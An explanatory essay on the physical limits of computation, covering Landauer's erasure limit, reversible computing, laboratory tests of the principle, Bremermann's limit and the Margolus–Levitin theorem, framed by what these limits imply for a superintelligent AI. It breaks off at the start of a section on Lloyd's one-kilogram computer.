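# Physical limits of computation and what they imply for superintelligence

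## What a physical limit on computation is

Physical limits of computation are the maximum amounts of information that the laws of nature allow a machine to store and process with a given amount of energy, matter, space and time. They exist because a computer is a physical object. It stores each digit as the state of some piece of matter, such as the electric charge on silicon or the magnetisation of part of a disk, and each step of a calculation changes such a state. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (Beenakker, 2007) starts from a favourite saying of the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, "Information is physical."

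A physical limit stays fixed as technology improves, unlike most of the limits that computer engineers meet, such as how narrow a wire a factory can print. Beenakker argues that once a computer reaches the limits set by the constants of nature, nobody will build a faster one, however ingenious they are.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind credit the recent success of AI to scaling: larger models, more data and more computation. If more computation keeps bringing more capability, limits on computation matter for AI too. A limit binds when it stops growth while the others still leave room. In a restaurant kitchen with ten ovens and one cook, the cook is the binding limit, so adding another oven would not increase the number of meals. For a superintelligent system that tried to model the world and protect it, the question is which limit on computation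 would bind first, and whether the system's capability would keep growing until then.

### Bits, operations and energy

A bit is the unit of information, a choice between two distinguishable states. A light switch, up or down, holds one bit. An operation is one elementary logical step on one or a few bits. For example, stairwell wiring that lights a lamp when exactly one of two switches is up performs one operation. This operation is irreversible, meaning that nobody can recover its inputs from its output, because a lit lamp doesn't show which switch is up. Erasing a bit is the simplest irreversible operation, just as you can't tell from a clean blackboard what was written on it.

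Computers do arithmetic by chaining such steps. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. Working out 15 per cent of a restaurant bill takes one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, and FLOP/J is the number performed per joule of energy.

A FLOP consists of many operations, so figures in the two units are not directly comparable. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) counts a 64-bit FLOP as at least 64 operations, one for each bit of the result, and the circuit flips many more internal switches than that. FLOPs also vary in precision. Scientific supercomputers mostly calculate with 64-bit numbers, AI chips often use 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and each step down in precision multiplies the FLOPs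 per joule by two to four, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026).

The joule is the unit of energy, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is energy per second, measured in watts, and a kettle draws about 2,000 watts. Temperature measures how vigorously atoms move. Physicists measure it in kelvins above absolute zero, and a warm room is at 300 kelvins.

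Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a thing could be in, given what an outside observer knows about it. In bits, it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the actual arrangement. A new pack of cards in factory order has no entropy in its card order. A well-shuffled pack could be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders, so its entropy is about 226 bits. Heat carries entropy from one place to another, and the hotter the surroundings, the more energy it takes to transfer one bit of entropy to them.

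### Heat, speed, memory and delay

Four things run short as computation grows, and a different piece of physics stands behind each:

- Heat per erased bit. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T, the Landauer limit, because the second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall.
- Speed per unit of energy. A system with a given energy can pass through only so many distinguishable states per second, a consequence of quantum mechanics that goes by the name of the Margolus–Levitin theorem.
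- Memory per region. A region of given size and energy can hold only so many bits, the Bekenstein bound, which physicists reached by way of the entropy of black holes.
- Signal delay. Parts of a machine that lie far apart must wait for each other's results, because in the theory of relativity no signal outruns light.

Beenakker ties the constraint on heat to Boltzmann's constant, the constraint on speed to Planck's constant, and the constraint on signals to the speed of light. Memory should be included too, since any computation needs space to hold its data as well as time to run. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, derive a limit on how much time a computer could gain from relativistic effects such as time dilation, and they interpret the Bekenstein bound as the corresponding limit on memory.

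Energy enters this list in two ways. The limit on speed depends on the energy a machine contains, including the energy in its mass, so a kilogram of matter has a maximum computing speed. In principle, the machine can reuse that energy at every step. The limit on heat depends on the energy that flows through the machine and leaves as waste, so the output of a power station limits how many bits can be erased per second. Gurses makes the same distinction between the reversible steps that a given mass allows and the irreversible operations that a given power sustains.

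Light travels only 10 centimetres in one tick of a processor that ticks three billion times a second. A signal needs at least 43 thousandths of a second to cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and more than eight minutes to get from the Sun to the Earth. The larger a computer is, the longer signals take to cross it. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on hypothetical minds that would run on computers of astronomical size, describes a trade-off between compact machines with short delays and extended swarms with more power and longer delays. It adds that delay may matter more than the total available power or computation.

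### Bounds, estimates and records

Writing on this subject mixes numbers with very different levels of support, often in one paragraph. A proved bound, such as the Margolus–Levitin theorem, follows from accepted physics and holds for every design that meets its premises. It does not show that any machine can come near the limit, and it is only as secure as the physics it rests on. Gurses lists the physics behind the limits in the capability scale (the second law of thermodynamics, quantum mechanics, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics, all as known in 2026) and notes that a discovery could change the minimum energy of an operation.

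Estimates of what a design could achieve depend on assumptions about devices as well as on physics. Gurses reports two estimates for computers that use roughly the whole output of a star. Robert Bradbury, who proposed nested shells of computers around a star, assumed 10^-16 joules per operation and arrived at 10^42 operations per second. The astronomer Jason Wright assumed that each operation uses only the energy set by the Landauer limit and got about 10^47. The power is about the same in both, so nearly all of the hundred-thousandfold difference comes from the assumed energy per operation. A device that used less energy per operation would exceed Bradbury's figure without violating any law of physics. Wright's figure relies on a proved bound instead of a guess about devices, but it still assumes that somebody could build the structure and run it at that limit.

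Records describe machines that exist. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, leads the November 2026 list of the fastest supercomputers from TOP500 (2026) with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even a record depends on how it was measured. LineShine reached that rate on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data, it reached 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one per cent as much. El Capitan, the American machine that held first place through 2025, performed 1.81 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack while drawing 29.7 megawatts, by the figures in Gurses, or about 1.6 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP.

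Dividing a physical bound by the current record, with both in the same unit, shows how much room for improvement physics leaves. The ratio does not measure how much of that room engineers can ever use.

### Superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds the performance of large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the technology to that of 2010 because people with unlimited technology could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. A collective of millions of copies of one AI system could qualify as a superintelligence,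 but AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not because each is superhuman in only one domain.

That is a high bar, but it is far short of omnipotence. Genewein and colleagues list physical limits on such a system: the speed of light, the Landauer limit, the Bekenstein bound and Bremermann's limit (a proposed maximum processing rate per kilogram). They also list limits that have little to do with hardware. Experiments on organisms or economies must run in real time unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them. Building things takes time and materials, measurements have finite precision, and some mathematical problems are intractable or have no general method of solution.

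They also concede that a list like this does not easily settle whether a particular feat, such as restoring the pre-industrial climate, is possible. For that, someone has to work out how much energy, memory, time and data the task would need.

### The brain-equivalent

A figure like 10^25 FLOP/s is hard to interpret by itself, so writers on the subject often divide it by an estimate for one human brain. One brain-equivalent is 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches the central figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), an investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith also found it plausible that the amount needed is anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17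 FLOP/s, and put the chance that it is more than 10^21 below 10 per cent.

The most common way to get such a number is to multiply the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, by how often neurons fire, counting each signal that arrives at a synapse as one or a few steps of calculation. Among the estimates that Carlsmith collects, the physicist Max Tegmark multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and about one firing per second, and gets 10^15. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes half as many connections per neuron, a hundred firings per second and five bits per signal, and gets about 10^17. Estimates made this way range from 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they assume different inputs, chiefly the number of synapses and the firing rate. Their shared method is weak support for any of them, because a flaw in it would make them all wrong.

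A deeper uncertainty is how much of the brain's biology matters to what it can do. Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that imitating a brain would take anywhere from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Neuroscientists don't yet know which level of detail is enough. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

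The question is also partly ill-posed. Carlsmith compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can calculate how many bricks would be enough to bridge the same river, but that number is not the minimum needed or a property of the steel. Sharma, who prefers a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s, also treats the brain-equivalent as a yardstick and warns that counts are accurate only to within a factor of ten. LineShine's record comes to about 2,200 brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, 22 at 10^17, or 220,000 at 10^13.

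### More operations and more capability

By any of those counts, LineShine does more processing than a single brain, but while it runs Linpack it only solves equations. Operations measure how much processing a machine does. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do well, and it also depends on software, training, data, and memory that can deliver the data in time.

Computation and capability can each grow without the other. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance about threefold a year over the past decade, so a system can gain capability on unchanged hardware. They also point out that giving more computation to a naive brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems. Running more copies of a system does not make any one copy more intelligent, though a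 large, well-organised group might achieve what no member could. They consider it an open research question which tasks this would work for.

Chess shows that a computer can be highly capable even when a limit on operations rules out provably perfect performance. Provably perfect play would require exhaustively searching a game tree too large even for very advanced computers, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could not do it. Existing chess engines beat every human player by searching a tiny, well-chosen part of that tree.

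## The heat cost of erasing one bit

The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvins, about room temperature, and 2.9 × 10^-23 joules at 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of empty space. At room temperature, one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits, or about 44 million terabytes.

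The same limit applies to electronic, magnetic and chemical memories. But it restricts only irreversible operations, and a computation can in principle avoid nearly all of them.

### Two states become one

Imagine a box that contains a single gas particle and has a removable wall across the middle. A particle in the left half stands for 0 and a particle in the right half for 1. The box sits in a room at temperature T. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle on the left, whichever side it started on. One procedure has three steps:

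1. Pull out the wall, so that the particle wanders through the whole box.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right-hand end until it reaches the middle. The particle keeps hitting the piston, so pushing it takes work.
3. Put the wall back and withdraw the piston. The particle is now on the left, and the bit reads 0.

A gas of one particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Adding up pressure times change in volume as the box shrinks to half its volume gives kT ln 2 of work. The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is unchanged at the end, and all the work has gone into the room as heat.

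Any procedure that erases a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat on average into surroundings at temperature T. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W. Before the erasure the bit could be in two states, so its entropy was k ln 2. Afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy is zero. By the second law the total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q is at least kT ln 2. Landauer made this argument in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, and added that it does not guarantee that any device can reach the minimum.

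The argument depends on using one procedure for both starting states. Landauer pictured the bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a ridge. Someone who knows the particle is in the wrong valley can push it over the ridge, slow it on the way down and recover all the energy used. If they know it is already in the right valley, they can leave it alone. But a computer's circuits apply the same push whatever the data. Without friction, no single push can bring both starting states to the same end state, because the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, and the reversed process would have one starting point and two different outcomes. The difference between the starting states must therefore survive somewhere, and in practice it ends up in the random motion of atoms outside the memory.

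Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, adds that entropy usually leaves a computer as heat but can also leave by, for example, disordering the arrangement of something in the environment. He also explains that whether erasing a bit wastes work depends on how the bit got its value. If the value was random, erasure only moves entropy from the memory to the room, and running the procedure backwards would recover the work. If an earlier step of the computation had fixed the value, pulling out the wall lets the particle spread into the empty half without doing any work, and the work it could have done is permanently lost. Most bits inside a running computer have values fixed this way, so most of the heat from erasing them is avoidable.

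### Maxwell's demon

Landauer's principle also settled a nearly century-old puzzle about the second law. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined, in 1867, a tiny demon guarding a door between two chambers of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, the demon makes one chamber hot and the other cold without doing any work. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, which the second law forbids.

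In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box. Bennett (1982) describes one cycle of such a machine in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*. The demon puts a wall across the box and checks which half the molecule is in. It slides a piston into the empty half, removes the wall and lets the molecule push the piston back out, which yields kT ln 2 of work. The gas is then back in its initial state, and heat from the room has turned entirely into work.

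Léon Brillouin and others thought that measurement must dissipate enough energy to offset the demon's gain. Bennett showed that a measurement can in principle dissipate as little energy as one likes, provided that the demon records the result in a blank memory. After the cycle, however, the memory holds either "left" or "right", and the demon must blank it before the next cycle. Blanking the memory reduces two possible states to one, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat and cancels the gain.

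A demon with plenty of blank memory could postpone erasure and the heat it releases, so blank memory is a kind of fuel. Bennett calculates that a tape of N zeros can yield NkT ln 2 of work as it fills with random digits. A blank terabyte drive at room temperature would supply about 2 × 10^-8 joules.

Before this analysis, many physicists had assumed that every elementary step of information processing must dissipate about kT of energy as heat. The mathematician John von Neumann said so in a 1949 lecture. According to Bennett, only destroying information has to release a minimum amount of heat, while measuring, copying onto blank memory and calculating have no such minimum.

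### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic routinely destroys information. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1, so three of its four possible inputs give 0.

The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, avoids this loss. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. The gate swaps the inputs 110 and 111 and leaves the other six possible inputs unchanged. Each output therefore comes from exactly one input, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits. Bennett notes that this gate, with some inputs held constant, can compute anything that conventional gates can.

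Landauer had already described the same gate in 1961, but he doubted that a machine made of such gates would be useful. Its memory would fill up with intermediate results, and clearing them for the next job would require the erasures the machine had avoided while running.

*Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) shows how a computer can clear its intermediate results without irreversibly erasing them. These results are not random. The computation produced them, so it can also remove them. The machine keeps every intermediate result while computing the answer, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the memory holding the intermediate results to its blank state.

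Suppose a lift may move only if the doors are shut (a), the load is within the limit (b) and somebody has pressed a button (c). All three bits are 1. Three more bits start at 0. Two of them, x and y, hold intermediate results, and the third holds the answer.

| Step | x | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute: flip x if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute: flip y if x and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
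| Copy: flip the answer if y is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute: flip y if x and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute: flip x if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine ends with its inputs, the answer and two clean working bits. It took five steps to do what two AND gates could have done. Clearing the answer later still requires erasing one bit, but the number of bits erased depends on the length of the answer, not of the computation.

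Bennett proved that this works for any computation. The reversible version takes about twice as many steps, plus the copying. The main drawback is memory, because a computation of n steps needs about n records of its history. Splitting the job into segments and cleaning up after each one cuts this to about 2√(ns) records, where s is the memory the original job used, but doubles the time again. For a job of a trillion steps that uses a million memory cells, the temporary storage falls from a trillion records to two billion.

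By 1991 Landauer had accepted the point. In *Information is Physical*, he wrote in summary that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

### Measuring the heat

The principle went untested for about fifty years, partly because 10^-21 joules is too little heat to measure directly. Tests became practical once physicists could infer the heat from the path of a single particle and the known forces on it.

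A group in Lyon published the first test of erasure in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account. The group's bit was a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, creating two valleys where the bead could rest. At full laser power, the bead would have hopped between valleys by chance only about once every 3,000 seconds.

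To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the ridge by dimming the laser, moved the cell of water so that the flow dragged the bead towards the valley for 0, and raised the ridge again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting and calculated the heat from the bead's motion. The average heat fell towards the Landauer limit as the cycles grew longer.

The bead ended in the correct valley at most about 95 per cent of the time, so the erasure was incomplete. Incomplete erasure has a lower minimum heat, about 0.49 kT at 95 per cent compared with 0.69 kT for complete erasure, so the comparison with the limit needed a correction. The experimenters also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the ridge, which they estimated from simulations to be about a tenth of the limit.

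Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) removed the need for that correction in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They tracked a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometres across, with a camera. Every hundredth of a second, a computer calculated the force the particle would feel in a landscape of two valleys and applied it with electrodes. This let them make the ridge between the valleys high enough for complete erasure. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a prediction of 0.693 kT.

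They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the ridge in the same way but did not tilt the landscape, so the particle could end on either side. That took 0.05 kT, close to the predicted zero. The difference between the two results is the best evidence that erasure requires energy because it merges two states into one, not because it moves the particle.

Some individual cycles used less energy than the limit, which doesn't contradict the principle because the limit applies to the average. Like the Lyon group, Jun and colleagues deliberately left out the energy used by the camera, the computer and the lamp. They tested the minimum energy needed to erase the memory itself, so their result doesn't show that a complete machine could erase a bit with 0.7 kT.

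In 2016 Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues tested nanomagnets, which are much closer to real computer memory than a particle in water is. Each one is so small that it acts as a single magnet pointing in one of two directions. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the directions and a second selected one of them, a procedure Bennett had described in 1982. A laser probe tracked the magnetisation. Erasing a bit at 300 kelvins released about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, some 44 per cent above the limit but within two standard deviations of it. The result extends the principle to solid magnets, but the measurement was less precise than the one for the particle in water, and it excludes the energy needed to generate the fields.

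Two later experiments tested the principle in quantum systems. The review *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020) lists one from 2018 by Yan and colleagues, who used a single trapped ion. Two internal states of the ion served as the bit, and its vibration in the trap served as the surroundings. Such small surroundings change noticeably when they absorb heat, so the group tested an equation that accounts for this change rather than testing the simple minimum. The result supports the quantum form of the principle, but a computer releases its heat into far larger surroundings.

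Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, tested a general equation that connects entropy and energy, from which Landauer's minimum follows as a special case. They raised a barrier between two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms within about 2 milliseconds and followed the disturbance for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and reconstructed how energy, entropy and correlations changed. The results agreed with quantum field theory. The experiment did not erase a bit, and very little energy passed into the environment.

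### Speed and errors

All of these tests approach the minimum only when the erasure is slow. The friction on a particle dragged through water is proportional to its speed, so covering the same distance in half the time produces twice the frictional heat. The total heat is the Landauer limit plus an extra amount inversely proportional to the time allowed.

Jun and colleagues measured this extra heat. By their fit, a cycle of 15 seconds releases about 2.1 kT, three times the minimum, and a cycle of 150 seconds releases about 0.85 kT. Their particle needs roughly 15 seconds to drift between the valleys, which are five thousandths of a millimetre apart. That time grows with the square of the distance, so a bit whose two states were a thousand times closer together could switch a million times faster for the same heat, if nothing else changed.

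Reversible machines face a similar trade-off between speed and heat. Bennett's 1973 paper describes a computer whose parts move by random thermal jostling, as molecules do in a living cell. It steps backwards nearly as often as forwards, and a weak driving force makes it drift slowly forwards. When the force supplies much less than kT per step, the speed is proportional to the energy used per step, so a machine that uses a hundredth of kT per step runs at about a hundredth of its top speed. A reversible computer can therefore run at a useful speed while releasing less heat per step than the Landauer limit, but it would have to run infinitely slowly to release none.

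Edward Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer that would avoid even this. It is made of perfectly hard balls that bounce off mirrors and each other without friction or loss of speed. But each collision roughly doubles any small error in the balls' positions. Bennett calculated that an error of one part in 10^15 would ruin the computation after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect balls, the varying gravitational pull of turbulence in nearby stars would ruin it within a few hundred.

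The machine therefore has to correct its errors, which again requires erasure. To repair a flipped bit, it must first identify which bit flipped and store that result in memory. It cannot clear this record by uncomputing, because the error came from random noise outside the computation, and running the computation backward will not reproduce it. The machine has to erase the record, which releases heat.

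The minimum heat from correcting errors depends on how often they occur. If one bit in a million flips at random in each step, the errors have an entropy of about 2 × 10^-5 bits per stored bit, so correcting them releases at least that fraction of the Landauer limit per stored bit per step. This is a small amount of heat, but the total grows with the size of the memory and the length of the run, and the correcting circuits make errors too. In his *Notes*, Bennett considered the thermodynamics of error correction to be still in its infancy.

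### Norton's objection

The philosopher of science John Norton has argued since the late 1990s, at first with his colleague John Earman, that the standard proofs fail. Their first argument was a dilemma about Maxwell's demon. If the demon obeys the second law, it cannot succeed, and no principle about information is needed to explain why. If it doesn't obey the second law, a principle derived from that law cannot rule out its success.

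Bennett considers this the strongest objection and grants that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He defends it as explaining which operations must release heat, a point that even von Neumann and Brillouin had got wrong.

In "Eaters of the Lotus" (2005), Norton challenged the derivation itself, which assigns an entropy of k ln 2 to a bit with two equally likely values. A real memory cell always holds one definite value, and the wall keeps the particle on one side of the box. On this view, the k ln 2 describes somebody's ignorance of the cell, or a large collection of cells, and not a quantity that could turn into heat. The heat in the box procedure comes from removing the wall and letting the particle expand freely. Norton argues that nobody has proved that every method of erasure must include this step.

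The best reply starts from mechanics rather than from the entropy of a single cell. In mechanics, two different microscopic states never evolve into the same one. Suppose a fixed procedure turns both 0 and 1 into 0. The microscopic states that counted as 0, and the equally numerous ones that counted as 1, must now all fit among the states that count as 0. This is possible only if the surroundings spread over twice as many states as before, which raises their entropy by k ln 2.

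This argument still assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and that the procedure is applied to 0s and 1s equally often. Norton's criticism is therefore partly right, because the heat requirement applies to a procedure repeated over many bits, not to a single erasure of one cell.

Earman and Norton also proposed a demon that seems never to erase anything. Its program has one routine for when the memory holds "left" and another for when it holds "right". Because each routine runs for only one memory value, it can reset the memory without generating heat. Bennett answers that both routines end by jumping back to the program's first instruction. This jump merges two possible states of the machine into one, which generates as much heat as an explicit erasure.

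A later argument, in Norton's "All Shook Up" (2013), is a stronger objection to reversible computing than to Landauer's limit. Heat constantly jostles molecular devices and can undo any step. Making a step 20 times as likely to stay complete as to slip back dissipates about 3 kT, whether or not the step erases anything. If every step must be this reliable, reversible logic saves no energy at the molecular scale.

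Bennett's jostling computer needs that assurance only in its last step. Earlier steps can slip back, as long as the machine drifts forwards overall and stays in its final state once it gets there. In the 1973 analysis, a machine that uses a hundredth of kT per step needs less than 6 kT extra in the last step to have a 95 per cent chance of being in its final state. The disagreement is over whether a complete and useful computer can tolerate slipping in all the other steps, and nobody has built one that settles it. If Norton is right, real machines need more energy than Landauer's limit, so the limit still holds as a minimum for erasure.

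### Reversible hardware

Engineers have a more immediate reason to build reversible chips, which is that ordinary chips produce far more heat than the Landauer limit. An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and drains it to represent a 0, and the energy in that charge turns into heat every time. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply to be reused. As with the bead in water, doubling the time each change takes halves the loss.

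According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reversible logic working in test systems in the 1990s. The most prominent recent chip is Ice River, from the London start-up Vaire Computing. Its built-in power supply is a resonator in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum.

Ice River is a test chip with simple circuits. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and had deliberately left the logic (shift registers and adders) unoptimised. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors, where anything above 1.0 is a net gain, of 1.77 for a capacitor array and 1.41 for an adder at 500 million cycles a second. If the factor is the energy an ordinary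 circuit would use divided by the energy the chip drew, 1.41 means a saving of 29 per cent, which would fit the cut of around 30 per cent in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*.

Vaire is aiming for much more than a 30 per cent saving in an adder. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, and says Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. The adder result shows that a chip made by ordinary manufacturing methods can recycle some of its energy at a practical speed, but it doesn't test whether a computer can run below the Landauer limit.

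Cooling is another way to bring hardware closer to the limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip at −269 °C, about 4 kelvins. That is roughly 2 × 10^-22 joules, less than a tenth of the Landauer limit at room temperature. But a refrigerator must do work to pump the heat into the room. Even an ideal refrigerator releases more than 70 joules into a room at 300 kelvins for each joule it removes at 4 kelvins, which brings the total energy per flip to five times the room-temperature limit. Cooling therefore saves energy on erasure only if the surroundings that finally receive the heat are also cold.

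## How fast one kilogram of matter could compute

The best-known estimate of how fast one kilogram of matter could compute is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd derived it in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) from the energy in a kilogram of mass and a theorem about how quickly a quantum system can change. The Landauer limit does not restrict this figure, because the operations can be reversible, but even a reversible operation takes a minimum time that depends on how much energy the machine has.

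The theorem is secure. Since 2017, however, physicists have known that it does not limit every kind of computer.

### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He used "processing" to mean sending bits along connections inside the system, such as those between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit. He included the power supply in the mass.

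Bremermann's argument starts from the fact that a computer must represent each bit physically. Suppose it represents bits with energy, which instruments can measure only to within some amount ΔE. A total energy E then divides into E/ΔE detectable portions. If the presence or absence of each portion stands for one bit, the machine can represent E/ΔE bits at a time. By Einstein's equation E = mc², a machine of mass m can use at most mc² of energy. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot determine energy more finely than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

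Putting these together gives at most mc²/h bits per second. For one kilogram that is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, now called Bremermann's limit. Bremermann's own figure per gram was the same result rounded up.

The last step is the weak one, because it misreads the relation between energy and time. The relation concerns how fast a system changes, not how long somebody needs to measure its energy, as Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had explained in 1961, the year before Bremermann published his conjecture. Deffner and Campbell (2017) recount in their review, *Quantum speed limits*, that Heisenberg proposed the relation in 1927 on grounds of plausibility, and that a sound version took almost twenty years to find. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm showed that a system whose energy has a standard deviation of ΔE needs at least h/(4ΔE) to change into a fully distinguishable state. Lloyd lists the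 misreading among the criticisms of Bremermann's work, along with the neglect of the fact that many different states can have the same energy.

Bremermann later based another argument on Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a noisy channel can carry. In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* (1990), Bekenstein and Schiffer report that critics rejected this version too, because Shannon's formula belongs to classical physics and Bremermann's link between noise and quantum uncertainty was obscure.

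But they also found a better argument for nearly the same limit. If a signal lasting a time τ is treated as repeating, it carries its energy in packets, or quanta, whose sizes are whole multiples of h/τ. With a budget of two units of h/τ, four signals are possible: no quanta, one quantum of one unit, two quanta of one unit each, or one quantum of two units. In general, a budget of n units allows at most 2^n signals, so the signal carries at most n bits. A signal with energy E has a budget of Eτ/h units, so it carries at most E/h bits per second. For the energy in one kilogram, this is exactly Bremermann's number.

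This partly vindicates Bremermann, but only for communication. Bekenstein and Schiffer left computation out of their review because they thought physicists did not yet understand well enough how its elementary steps relate to storing and sending information.

### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Mandelstam and Tamm's result leaves open the possibility that a machine with little energy could be fast, because a system with a low average energy can still have an enormous spread in energy if it has a small chance of being at a very high energy. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). They proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/4E to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can always tell apart from the starting state. E is measured from the system's ground state, the lowest energy it can have.

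The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies E_0, E_1, E_2 and so on, where E_0 is zero. Let p_n be the probability of finding the energy E_n. Each part has a phase, which behaves like the hand of a clock and turns at a rate proportional to the energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ), where ħ = h/2π.

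At the start all the hands point the same way and S is 1. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one when the hands, each weighted by its probability, cancel out and S is 0. The earliest possible time for this follows in three steps:

1. For every x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
2. Set x = E_n t/ħ, multiply both sides by p_n and add up over all the energies. The cosines add up to the real part of S, the sines to minus its imaginary part, and the energies to the average E. The result is Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.
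3. When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

A rare part with very high energy doesn't help, because its hand turns quickly but has too little weight to cancel the others.

Some systems reach the limit exactly. In an equal combination of the ground state and a state of energy 2E, the phase of the first stays fixed while the phase of the second advances by half a turn in a time h/4E. Their contributions to the overlap with the starting state then cancel. After the same time again, the system is back where it started. Accepting states that are only almost distinguishable saves little time. Reducing the overlap to a tenth takes at least 88 per cent of h/4E, according to a formula in *Complexity Is Simple!* (Cottrell and Montero, 2017).

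A machine that only flips between two states cannot compute much. Margolus and Levitin also studied systems that run through a long cycle of states, each fully distinguishable from all the others. Each step in such a cycle takes at least about h/2E, twice the minimum for a flip between two states. At that rate, each joule of energy added to a computer increases its maximum speed by about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

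### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary computer he called the "ultimate laptop", which has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as usable energy, it has mc² = 9.0 × 10^16 joules, about as much as a one-gigawatt power station produces in three years.

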